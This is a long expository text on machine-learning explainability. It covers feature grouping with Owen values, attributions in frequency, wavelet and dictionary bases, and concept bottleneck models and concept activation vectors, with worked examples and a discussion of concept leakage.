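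A useful group may also span different parts of the text. Suppose one passage says that a bridge opened two years after a tunnel, and another says that the tunnel opened in 1931. The model can work out that the bridge opened in 1933 only if it has both statements, so this is another case of the product x₁x₂. Grouping by passage would put the two statements in separate groups.

Learned groups could in principle cross such boundaries, but the evidence from text is weak. In the MultiRC experiment, You et al. started from tokens and smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens to get more continuous stretches. The resulting groups had an overlap of only 0.176 with the text that people had marked as evidence, about the same as the 0.177 for LIME's top tokens.

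### Owen values for nested groups

Owen values, which can keep the one-hot columns of a category together, can also keep the sentences of a passage together and divide the passage's share of an output among them. Suppose there are m groups, and unit i belongs to a group G with g members. Its Owen value is

φᵢ = Σ_R Σ_T [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ T) ].

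R runs over all collections of the other groups, and T runs over all subsets of G that exclude i. The value v(R ∪ T) is the output when all units in R's groups and all units in T are present. As with one-hot columns, the values within a group add up to the group's Shapley value, so the sentence-level and passage-level explanations are consistent.

Owen values also need fewer runs, because they never combine part of one passage with part of another. For the 12 sentences in the example, computing them exactly takes 176 different prompts instead of 4,096. Splitting the sentences directly into words would still take more than 12 million. If an analyst instead halves the text repeatedly, a 256-word prompt takes 43,692 runs, or 512 runs if the analyst follows only the half with the larger attribution at each step.

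The drawback is that the attributions depend on the hierarchy. Suppose an answer requires three sentences, and the model fails if any is missing. Each sentence has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the first two are in one passage and the third is in another, the first two have Owen values of ¼ each and the third has ½. If an editor moves the paragraph break so that the last two share a passage instead, the first gets ½ and the others get ¼ each. The attributions change even if the model's behaviour does not, so an analyst should report the hierarchy along with the values.

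### How coarse should a group be?

A coarse group can hide effects that cancel out. In the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", "dull" might contribute −0.40 to a sentiment score and "superb" +0.45. The sentence as a whole gets 0.05 and looks unimportant. An analyst who divides only the groups with large attributions would miss both effects.

Finer groups reveal such effects, but they need more runs, and each group may contain too little information for the model to use. In the photograph experiments by You and colleagues, errors rose as the groups shrank below 20% of the image, although more slowly for Sum-of-Parts than for the other methods.

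An analyst can test whether it is safe to split a group in two by comparing the effect of adding both parts with the sum of their separate effects. For "dull" and "superb", the separate effects sum to −0.40 + 0.45 = 0.05, which matches the effect of the whole sentence, so two attributions are accurate and more informative than one. The statements about the bridge and the tunnel have no effect separately but a large effect together, so the explanation should group them. The result can depend on the rest of the input, so the analyst should repeat the test with the other parts present and absent.

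Testing every pair of features in this way takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Finding interactions is also not enough to produce useful groups. Archipelago, an earlier method, does test pairs, but when You and colleagues gave the backbone only Archipelago's top groups, it misclassified 52.6% of the photographs, compared with 30.6% when they gave it the patches that SHAP ranked highest.

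## When does another basis, such as frequency, serve better?

Grouping inputs works when a model relies on particular parts of an input. The pitch of a musical note is spread across the whole recording, because it depends on how the sound repeats, and every time step contributes to the repetition. For a model that recognises notes by pitch, a group of all the time steps would be accurate but uninformative, and a smaller group would omit some of the evidence. The same recording can be expressed in a frequency basis, where one or two frequencies may account for the whole prediction.

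### Explaining a wrapped model

To explain a model M in another basis without retraining it, an engineer can attach the inverse transform in front of it. In *Explanation Space*, Shahbaz Rezaei and Xin Liu write the new features as z = F(x) and the wrapped model as

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)).

M′ makes the same predictions as M, and any attribution method can treat z as its input.

Suppose f = x₁ − x₂ and x = (3, 1), so the output is 2. With baselines of zero, the two inputs receive attributions of 3 and −1. The same input can be described by its half-sum s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 2 and half-difference d = (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 1. The wrapper recovers x₁ = s + d and x₂ = s − d, so the wrapped model is (s + d) − (s − d) = 2d. The half-sum then receives an attribution of 0 and the half-difference receives 2.

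Both explanations add up to 2 and describe the model exactly. A reader would conclude from the inputs that two quantities have opposite effects, and from the half-sum and half-difference that the model ignores the overall level and responds only to the contrast. She will probably prefer the inputs if x₁ and x₂ are an applicant's income and debts. If they are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, the contrast is more useful because it indicates an edge.

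The example also shows how an analyst could abuse the method. The half-difference is half the model's output. For any linear model, an analyst can choose a basis in which one coordinate is the output itself, and that coordinate then receives the entire attribution. The explanation would be as short as possible but circular, since it would attribute an output of 2 to the output being 2. A useful basis needs features that readers understand independently of the model, as engineers understand frequencies.

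### Sound and heartbeats

Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues applied the idea to sound and heart recordings in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. LRP normally stops at the time steps. But the inverse Fourier transform expresses the value at each time step as a sum of contributions from the frequencies, so LRP can go one layer further and divide each time step's relevance among the frequencies in proportion to those contributions.

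The same rule works in the two-input example. The half-sum contributes 2 to each input, while the half-difference contributes 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The half-sum receives (2/3) × 3 + (2/1) × (−1) = 0, and the half-difference receives (1/3) × 3 + (−1/1) × (−1) = 2, as before. Vielhaben's team combined the technique with LRP and, by attaching the inverse transform to the model, with three other attribution methods, although Rezaei and Liu describe the technique as limited to LRP.

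To test explanations against a known answer, the team mixed sine waves into signals of 2,560 time steps and trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies each signal contained. The network was right at least 99.7% of the time, so the researchers assumed that it relied on those frequencies. They measured the share of each explanation's positive relevance that fell on those four frequencies. Some explanations used a short-time Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies within each successive time window. "Sensitivity" uses only the gradient and ignores how strong each frequency is in the signal.

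| Frequencies computed over | LRP, little noise | LRP, much noise | Sensitivity, little noise | Sensitivity, much noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

LRP located the frequencies well when it used the whole signal. A short window shows when a frequency occurs but separates neighbouring frequencies poorly. These test signals did not change over time, so the windows reduced frequency resolution without adding useful information about timing. Speech does change over time, which makes it harder to choose between timing and frequency resolution.

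The test does not show whether the explanation can reveal that the network relied on a frequency's absence. To answer that a signal contains only two of the four frequencies, the network has to detect that the other two are absent. But this rule always assigns zero relevance to a frequency with zero amplitude, however much its absence affected the answer.

Vielhaben and colleagues also planted a shortcut in real recordings. They added noise to spoken zeros only and trained a digit classifier, which then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The only sign of this in the explanation by time step was that the silent stretches before and after the word had become relevant. In the frequency explanation, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. An engineer could recognise that pattern as a fault without knowing about the experiment.

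The evidence from a heartbeat classifier is weaker. Frequency zero, the average level of the signal, was the most relevant component in 44.3% of samples. The paper calls this a majority and concludes that the model relied on a shortcut instead of the features cardiologists use. But nobody had planted a shortcut, and the preprocessing padded each beat to a fixed length, so the average may partly reflect how long the beat lasted.

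### What "absent" means in each space

A new basis can also change what it means to remove a feature. Suppose a motion sensor records 2, 2, 5, 5. If an attribution method sets the third value to zero, the model receives 2, 2, 0, 5, with a sudden dip that the sensor never recorded. Rezaei and Liu propose a difference space, which keeps the starting value and then lists each change: 2, 0, 3, 0. Setting the third of these features to zero means no change at that step, which gives the series 2, 2, 2, 2.

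Their minimum-zero space addresses a problem that arises when engineers subtract the average from each series, as they often do. If an appliance draws 0, 0, 4, 0 units of power, the average is 1 and the model receives −1, −1, 3, −1. A zero baseline then stands for average power, so an attribution method may give credit to moments when the appliance was idle. Minimum-zero space shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero and stores the shift as an extra feature, which gives 0, 0, 4, 0 and a shift of −1.

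In their experiments, Rezaei and Liu ignored the shift's attribution, because altering the shift moves the whole series, so most methods give it a very large value. However, the remaining attributions may no longer add up to the prediction. For example, if the model returns the third value, its output is 3. The third feature receives 4 and the shift receives −1, so an explanation without the shift is off by 1.

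Rezaei and Liu tried nine attribution methods on eight datasets. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet model with DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. The percentage is the share of predictions that changed class when the researchers set to zero every feature with a non-negligible attribution. The number in brackets is their sparsity score, which is higher when fewer features share the attribution. They did not report the score when the percentage was below 50%.

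| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Difference | Minimum-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 52% (0.58) | 97% (0.92) | 51% (0.43) | 51% (0.44) |
| Heart signals (ECG5000) | 4% | 44% | 100% (0.83) | 100% (0.37) |
| Hand movements (GunPoint) | 50% (0.44) | 68% (0.92) | 64% (0.65) | 48% |
| Household devices (ElectricDevices) | 100% (0.67) | 98% (0.60) | 99% (0.65) | 67% (0.77) |

The results broadly match what the signals would suggest. Engine noise is characterised by its frequencies, and a flat stretch in a heart signal means little is happening. However, Rezaei and Liu had expected difference space to suit hand movements best, but the frequency explanation was sparser. They suggest this is because the movements contain only a few low frequencies.

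The percentages in different columns are not directly comparable, because zeroing a frequency alters every time step, while zeroing a time step alters only that one. FordA has two classes, so we would expect a figure near 51% if the model assigned nearly every altered series to the same class.

### Which explanation is simpler?

Sparsity scores are supposed to help an analyst choose between spaces, but they can disagree. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. It treats each feature's share of the total attribution as a probability pᵢ and computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when a few features have most of the attribution. Rezaei and Liu instead rescale the attributions Eᵢ to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

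[ Σ (1 − Eᵢ) / (n − 1) ]^β,

where n is the number of features. The exponent β spreads out the scores without changing their order.

For one recording from ElectricDevices, the explanation had an entropy of 3.35 in frequency and 3.50 in time, so frequency looked simpler. The paper's own measure favoured time, with a score of 0.80 against 0.40 for frequency. According to the paper, the entropy result contradicts what a person sees in the two plots. The time explanation has twice as many features, and its many tiny attributions raise its entropy.

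An invented example with eight time steps and four frequencies shows how this happens.

| | Time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled attributions | 1, then 0.1 six times, then 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Sparsity with β = 1 (higher is simpler) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Entropy as a share of its maximum (lower is simpler) | 64% | 76% |

The last row uses another correction for length. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction because its representations also differ in size. The result here agrees with Rezaei and Liu's.

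Correcting for length is debatable. Rezaei and Liu require that, if two explanations are otherwise equally sparse, the one with more zero attributions count as sparser. Adding a minute of irrelevant silence to a recording would therefore improve the explanation's score, although the reader would still see the same few marked moments. Their measure also doesn't consistently give time a higher score than frequency for the household devices. With DeepLIFT, the average over the dataset is higher for time with the ResNet model (0.67 versus 0.60), but higher for frequency with the InceptionTime model (0.74 versus 0.67).

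Vielhaben and colleagues had a similar difficulty with spoken digits. Under LRP, the entropy was 6.00 for frequency, 6.69 for time and 7.26 for the combined time-frequency space, although the time-frequency plot looked more concentrated than the time plot. They suspected artefacts from the sharp edges of the windows. The number of features may also have mattered, since they counted 4,000 frequencies, 8,000 time steps and 40,000 time-frequency features. As shares of the maximum possible for each number of features, the entropies are about 72%, 74% and 69%, which makes time-frequency the most concentrated.

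None of these measures depends on what the features mean. A basis that included the model's own output would get a perfect score on all of them.

### Fitting the basis to the signal

Kechris, Dan and Atienza treat the choice of basis as part of the analyst's question. Their paper *Time series saliency maps* extends Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Fourier features are complex numbers, with an amplitude and a phase, so the paper derives a version that handles complex inputs and still produces attributions that add up to the change in output.

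They tested it on a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. For one estimate, which was off by less than one beat per minute, the explanation highlighted the true heart rate and its double, a natural overtone. For another, which was off by almost 27 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of time steps.

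That gap arises partly because deleting a frequency removes a rhythm from the whole recording, whereas deleting 3% of the time steps leaves the rhythm in the other 97%. Comparing the top frequencies with random ones would be fairer. Kechris and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a model that detects epileptic seizures from brain signals, which they separated into statistically independent sources. Deleting the most important source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.177, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

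No single space scored highest on all five benchmark datasets. The cepstrum, a transform based on the logarithm of the frequency spectrum, scored highest on three and the Fourier transform on one. On the fifth, the best space depended on which value replaced the deleted data. According to the paper, a badly chosen space can produce explanations that look clean but are misleading.

Frehr and colleagues' method, XACT, learns a mask over time-frequency features to find a small set that is enough for the prediction. Training favours masks that preserve the prediction, keep few features and vary smoothly, with an optional penalty for marking regions where the signal has almost no energy. XACT works with the short-time Fourier transform and with wavelets, which are short waves that each have a position and a scale. Wavelets can locate brief, high-frequency events precisely in time and slow ones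 precisely in frequency.

In a test based on telephone dialling tones, two frequencies in one short window determined the class, and up to four irrelevant frequencies could be just as loud. Of the two features each method ranked highest, on average 97.0% were correct for XACT, 93.3% for FreqRISE, which averages over thousands of random masks, and 83.6% for LRP. On real recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best on every measure.

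The sleep data also showed a weakness in a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers add features in order of importance and watch the model's output. With only FreqRISE's top features, the model gave the correct sleep stage an average probability of 0.95, although its accuracy on complete recordings was only 80%. A subset of the features can make a model more confident in the right answer than the full recording does, so Frehr's team advise caution with such scores.

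These explanations cover one recording at a time. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) looks for patterns that recur across a dataset. The method clusters the values that a convolutional network computes at each time step and treats each cluster as a concept. It then wraps the network in a Fourier transform and uses gradients to find the frequencies that make a recording resemble each cluster.

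On artificial signals whose classes differed in frequency, the concepts had no interpretable pattern in time but were concentrated in particular frequency bands, mostly the correct ones. On vibration recordings from machine bearings, the concepts largely separated healthy bearings from three kinds of fault, and one concept corresponded to a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz. The frequency results had no baseline for comparison, because earlier methods for extracting concepts from time series work only in the time domain. Holzapfel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the results help engineers.

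### From wavelets to dictionaries

Wavelets also suit images, where an edge has both a position and a size. Apart from scaling, the smallest wavelet transform takes the half-sum and half-difference of two neighbouring pixels. Repeating this step on the half-sums gives contrasts between larger and larger areas.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe two methods that use a wavelet basis. The Wavelet Attribution Method computes gradients for individual wavelets, and CartoonX learns a mask that keeps only a few of them. They argue that such fixed transforms cannot include patterns that experts already know or that a program has learned from data. Their own method, DictXAI, therefore replaces the basis with a dictionary of atoms, which can be any patterns the same size as the input. They also prefer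 patterns in the input to features inside the network because the same dictionary works for different models.

DictXAI begins by describing the input as a weighted sum of atoms d₁, …, d_K. It chooses the weights α that minimise

½ ‖ Σ αⱼdⱼ − x ‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|.

The left term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the right term penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. λ controls the strength of the right term. This procedure is called sparse coding.

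The weighted sum usually differs a little from x, and the model might give a different prediction for it. DictXAI therefore adds a residual atom d₀, which is whatever the other atoms left out. With the residual, the model receives exactly x, so the prediction stays the same.

Suppose again that x = (3, 1) and f = x₁ − x₂, and let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With λ = 0.5, the best weights are 1.5, 0 and 1. They rebuild the input as (2.5, 1), where f is 1.5 instead of 2. The residual atom (0.5, 0) accounts for the missing 0.5.

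An attribution method then divides the output among the atoms. The simplest option subtracts one weighted atom from the input and records the change:

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ).

In the example, the atoms receive 1.5, 0 and 0, and the residual receives 0.5, so the dictionary leaves a quarter of the output unexplained. A reader needs to see the residual's share because the residual has no stated meaning. Integrated Gradients and LRP also work, and LRP uses the same proportional rule as for frequencies.

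Schnake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dictionary:

- A learned dictionary comes from the data. For handwritten digits, the team learned 800 atoms that resemble pen strokes. Such atoms fit the data closely, but nobody has defined what each one means.
- An analytical dictionary comes from a formula. For the same digits, the team generated about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a known position, size and angle. Their meaning is clear, but the reconstruction error was almost twice as large, at 0.032 against 0.017.
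- A dictionary of constituents contains measurements of real components, such as the spectra of pure substances. Each atom stands for a physical thing, but the dictionary cannot describe a substance that is missing from the collection.

### One input, several descriptions

In a basis, every input has exactly one description. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions allows many. With the same three atoms, one can write (3, 1) exactly as

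3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 1)

or as

2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1).

For f = x₁ − x₂, the atoms receive 3, −1 and 0 in one description and 2, 0 and 0 in the other. The input, model, dictionary and total are the same in both descriptions, but only the first includes evidence against the prediction.

The sparsity rule selects the description whose absolute weights have the smaller sum. The sums are 4 and 3, so it selects the one without (0, 1). That choice depends on how the analyst scales the atoms. If the analyst shrinks (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.4), its weight has to rise from 1 to 2.5, which raises that description's sum from 3 to 4.5. The rule then selects the description with weights 3 and 1, although the shrunken atom represents the same pattern as before.

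The sparsity rule is therefore part of the explanation, and the analyst has to justify it. The rule doesn't depend on the model, so it gives the same weights whether the model responds to the combined pattern (1, 1), to the two inputs separately or to neither. Schnake and colleagues show that attributions from several common methods change smoothly with the input as long as the atoms used in the code stay the same. Their result doesn't show whether another set of atoms would have described the input equally well.

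An analyst can check how much this matters by varying λ, rescaling the atoms or using a different coding algorithm. If the same atoms remain important, the explanation does not depend much on the rule.

### Three tests of DictXAI

In their test on images, Schnake and colleagues stamped an artificial mark on every training image of the digit 6. Depending on the version of the test, the mark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied or a small signature. A network trained on these images could recognise the mark instead of the digit. For each explanation method, they ranked the features by how much their relevance overlapped with the known position of the mark. They then removed the top-ranked features from the training images, trained a new network and tested it on images in which the marks appeared equally often on all digits.

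At its best, DictXAI came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of a network that had never seen the marks. The Fourier method and both wavelet methods did not improve on the original network for the stripe and the dotted line. In the example images, removing their features visibly distorted the digits.

The comparison favours features that fit the mark. DictXAI learned its dictionary from the marked images, so its atoms could take the mark's shape, whereas a Fourier component spreads over the whole picture. The researchers also supplied the mark's position, which an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have. The results are therefore good evidence that a suitable dictionary helps to remove a known artefact, but weaker evidence that it would help someone find one.

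The heart test comes closer to that situation. Schnake's team trained a network to tell narrow from wide QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in a heart recording. Gradual widening of these spikes is a sign of higher heart disease risk. The team's dictionary held 300,000 waveforms with known widths, and the coding algorithm could use at most 150 of them per ten-second recording.

LRP on the time steps mostly highlighted the tallest parts of the signal. The atoms suggested a more specific explanation, that the network detects wide spikes and outputs "narrow" when it finds none. If so, noise that hides the spikes should push its outputs towards "narrow". The researchers added noise, and moderate amounts had this effect, although extreme amounts reversed it. Noise could have shifted the outputs for other reasons, but a successful prediction that the experiment could have refuted is stronger support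 than a plausible picture. In practice, a noisy recording could make the network miss a patient with a wide spike.

The third test used mass spectra, which record how much material a sample contains at each ratio of mass to charge. The dictionary contained 1,104 spectra, 48 from each of 23 microbes grown separately. Schnake and colleagues explained why the spectra of two mixtures of microbes had a high similarity score. With raw spectra, the explanation linked many microbes that the mixtures did not share. After they filtered out the broad background, almost all the relevance fell on the microbes present in both.

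In this dictionary, two of the 48 spectra of one microbe may be nearly identical, so the coding algorithm could assign the weight to either, or split it between them, with almost the same result. An attribution to a single spectrum would then be arbitrary, but a biologist could still see from the sum over all 48 how much that microbe contributed.

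## When should an explanation use concepts named by people?

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones. Unlike pixels, segments or frequencies, these concepts cannot be computed from an X-ray with a simple formula, so an engineer who wants to use them as explanation features needs examples that people have labelled. The engineer can use the labels to train a new model that predicts the concepts, or to test an existing model for them.

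### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took the first approach. In their design, one network h turns the input into k concept scores, and a second network g computes the answer from those scores alone:

ŷ = g(h(x)).

Each training example consists of an input, its true concept values and the right answer. The team compared three ways to train the two networks. Independent training teaches h to predict the concepts, and separately teaches g to predict the answer from the true concept values. Sequential training teaches h first and then trains g on the scores that h produces. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

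answer error + λ × concept error,

so a small λ lets h neglect the concepts if that improves the answers.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee X-rays, root mean square error | Birds, wrong species |
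|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Both datasets suited the method. Radiologists use the ten clinical concepts to assign the grade, and Koh and colleagues expect concept bottlenecks to work well in medicine because doctors often define a condition by a standard list of signs. In the bird dataset, the team removed noise from the labels by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, which makes the attributes unusually informative about the species.

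A user can also correct the model's concept scores. If the model reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as an artefact, she sets that score to zero and g recomputes the grade. Koh's team simulated such corrections, without radiologists, by replacing the model's scores with the recorded concept values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A correction changes only the model's description of the knee. If swelling predicts arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling score may make the grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

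### Testing an existing model for a concept

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), require no retraining, and the analyst can choose the concept after the model is finished. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affects a model's score for "doctor". Attributions for single pixels do not answer that question. The method has four steps:

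1. The analyst collects images that show the concept and images that do not.
2. The model processes all of them, and the analyst records the activations in one layer.
3. The analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with the concept.
4. For an image of interest, the analyst computes how fast the class score changes as the activations move along v. This is the gradient of the score multiplied by v.

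Suppose there are two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (2, 1) gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so a small move towards the concept raises the score. For another image, a gradient of (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2, so the same move lowers it. To summarise a whole class, the analyst can report the share of its images for which the result is positive.

Step 3 produces a vector even if the model does not represent the concept well. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of their ordinary bird network, the classifiers got 9% of attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even if the classifier is accurate, v may represent more than the concept. For example, if most of the "dog" photos were taken outdoors, v may partly represent grass.

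The result therefore depends on the labelled images, known as the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They fitted a linear model that predicted the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. For "corn field", the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

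They also computed activation vectors for 32 concepts with each dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.09 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), although most classifiers were fairly accurate. In a space with many dimensions, very different directions can separate the same examples, so the two vectors may still represent the same thing. But step 4 uses the direction itself, so the two vectors can lead to opposite conclusions. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

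They also found that the concepts were generally harder to learn than the scenes they were used to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder to predict from images than "bathroom" itself. Across the whole probe dataset, the median precision score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of an existing network. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the model recognises a bathroom by first finding a bathtub.

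### Concepts that a network learns for itself

The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola need no concept labels, because they learn h together with the rest of the model. The paper sets three conditions for the learned concepts:

- **Fidelity:** the concepts preserve the relevant information, so that a decoder can rebuild the input from them.
- **Diversity:** a few concepts that do not overlap are enough to describe each input. A penalty encourages the network to use few concepts at a time.
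- **Grounding:** people can immediately understand each concept. To help them, the researchers show the training examples on which the concept scores highest.

Training cannot guarantee grounding, because grounding depends on what a person sees in the examples. Methods that search activation space for directions without labels have the same problem.

On handwritten digits, a network with a handful of learned concepts reached 99.03% accuracy, compared with 99.11% without the penalty that keeps its explanations stable. One concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens, and it supported the predictions for both digits in the paper's example. Another scored highest on ornate twos and counted against one of the two predictions. Because the prediction is a sum, an analyst can remove a concept exactly by setting its coefficient to zero, without having to choose what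 to cover it with, as they would for an image segment.

The concepts a network learns may not be the ones specialists use. Koh's team trained a self-explaining network on the knee X-rays and tried to read the ten clinical concepts from it with linear classifiers. The error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. If specialists already have a vocabulary, this result favours training the model on it.

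### How a score can carry more than its name

A bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still not base its answers on them. In an invented example, a patient needs surgery only if she has both a bone spur and a narrow joint space, but the model has just one concept, "bone spur".

| Patient | Bone spur | Narrow space | Model's score for "bone spur" | Needs surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
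| A | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | 0.70 | No |
| C | No | Yes | 0.10 | No |
| D | No | No | 0.10 | No |

If g recommends surgery whenever the score is above 0.8, all four answers are right. The concept predictions are right too, since the score is above 0.5 for both patients who have a spur. But the true yes-or-no values could give at most three right answers, because they are the same for A and B. Researchers call this leakage, because the "bone spur" score also carries information about the joint space in the gap between 0.95 and 0.70.

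Leakage can make a correction harmful. A radiologist looks at patient B's X-ray, agrees that there is a spur, and sets the score to 1. The model then recommends surgery, although she has only confirmed the spur it had already predicted.

Joint training encourages leakage, because h can improve the answers by adjusting its scores. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage even when h learned its concepts without any information about the final task (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, and the expected accuracy was 50%, but the model reached 69%. Its confidence that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits,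 and that distance differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation of a concept sufficient if it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training on concept labels encourages the representation to be sufficient but does little to make it minimal.

### Measuring leakage

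Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the excess directly. Let cᵢ be a concept's true value, ĉᵢ its predicted score and y the right answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I(a, y) is the amount by which knowing a reduces it. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

In the surgery example, the true value of "bone spur" removes 38% of the uncertainty about surgery and the model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure applies the same comparison to the information that one concept's score carries about another concept.

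Accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage. In one test on artificial data, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell short by 30 percentage points. Across eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage generally lost more accuracy in this way, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-based measure, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

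A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The comparison used a single training run per design, but this reason for the low score follows from how ECBM works.

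### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to g. In the surgery example, A and B would then look the same. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounding, as it should.

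Parisini and colleagues likewise found almost no leakage when they rounded the scores and trained g on true concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about rounding. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of the data. The two results are compatible, because the leakage measure includes only information beyond the concepts' true values, and the true values of many meaningless concepts can themselves be informative.

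Other remedies work less well:

- A higher λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. At values above about 10, training often starts to fail.
- Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 leaks less than allowing any number.
- If the answer depends on the concepts in a non-linear way, a linear g makes leakage worse. This happened in seven of the nine comparisons that Parisini's team ran, so a network g that is easier to read can make the concept scores harder to interpret.
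- Removing correlations between concept representations does not make them independent. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the parts of the model assigned to others.

### When the vocabulary is incomplete

When concept scores are rounded, a missing concept shows up as lost accuracy. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. A bottleneck model without leakage will get some of these patients wrong, while a leaky one may encode information about the spread in its score for tumour grade.

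Before building the model, an engineer can check for an incomplete vocabulary by training several classifiers, from simple to complex, on the true concept values. If even the complex ones predict poorly, concepts are missing. On the bird data, such a classifier reached 100% accuracy with all the attributes and 84% after the researchers removed a large share of them. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task does not suit a concept-based model.

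*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), disagrees. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, the paper argues, and people will not accept a large loss of accuracy, so the model needs another way to use what the concepts omit. One option is a residual channel, a set of unnamed activations r(x) that g receives along with the concepts:

ŷ = g(h(x), r(x)).

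Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding one unnamed activation did not reliably capture a missing concept, and that the named scores still leaked. With a large residual channel, the model may also learn to ignore the concepts, so that correcting them has almost no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses this by also training the model to reduce its answer error when every concept score is replaced by its true value. In the surgery example, this would penalise a model that relies on the gap between 0.95 and 0.70, because both scores become 1. The model would have to get information about the joint space through the residual channel, and confirming patient B's spur would no longer change the answer.

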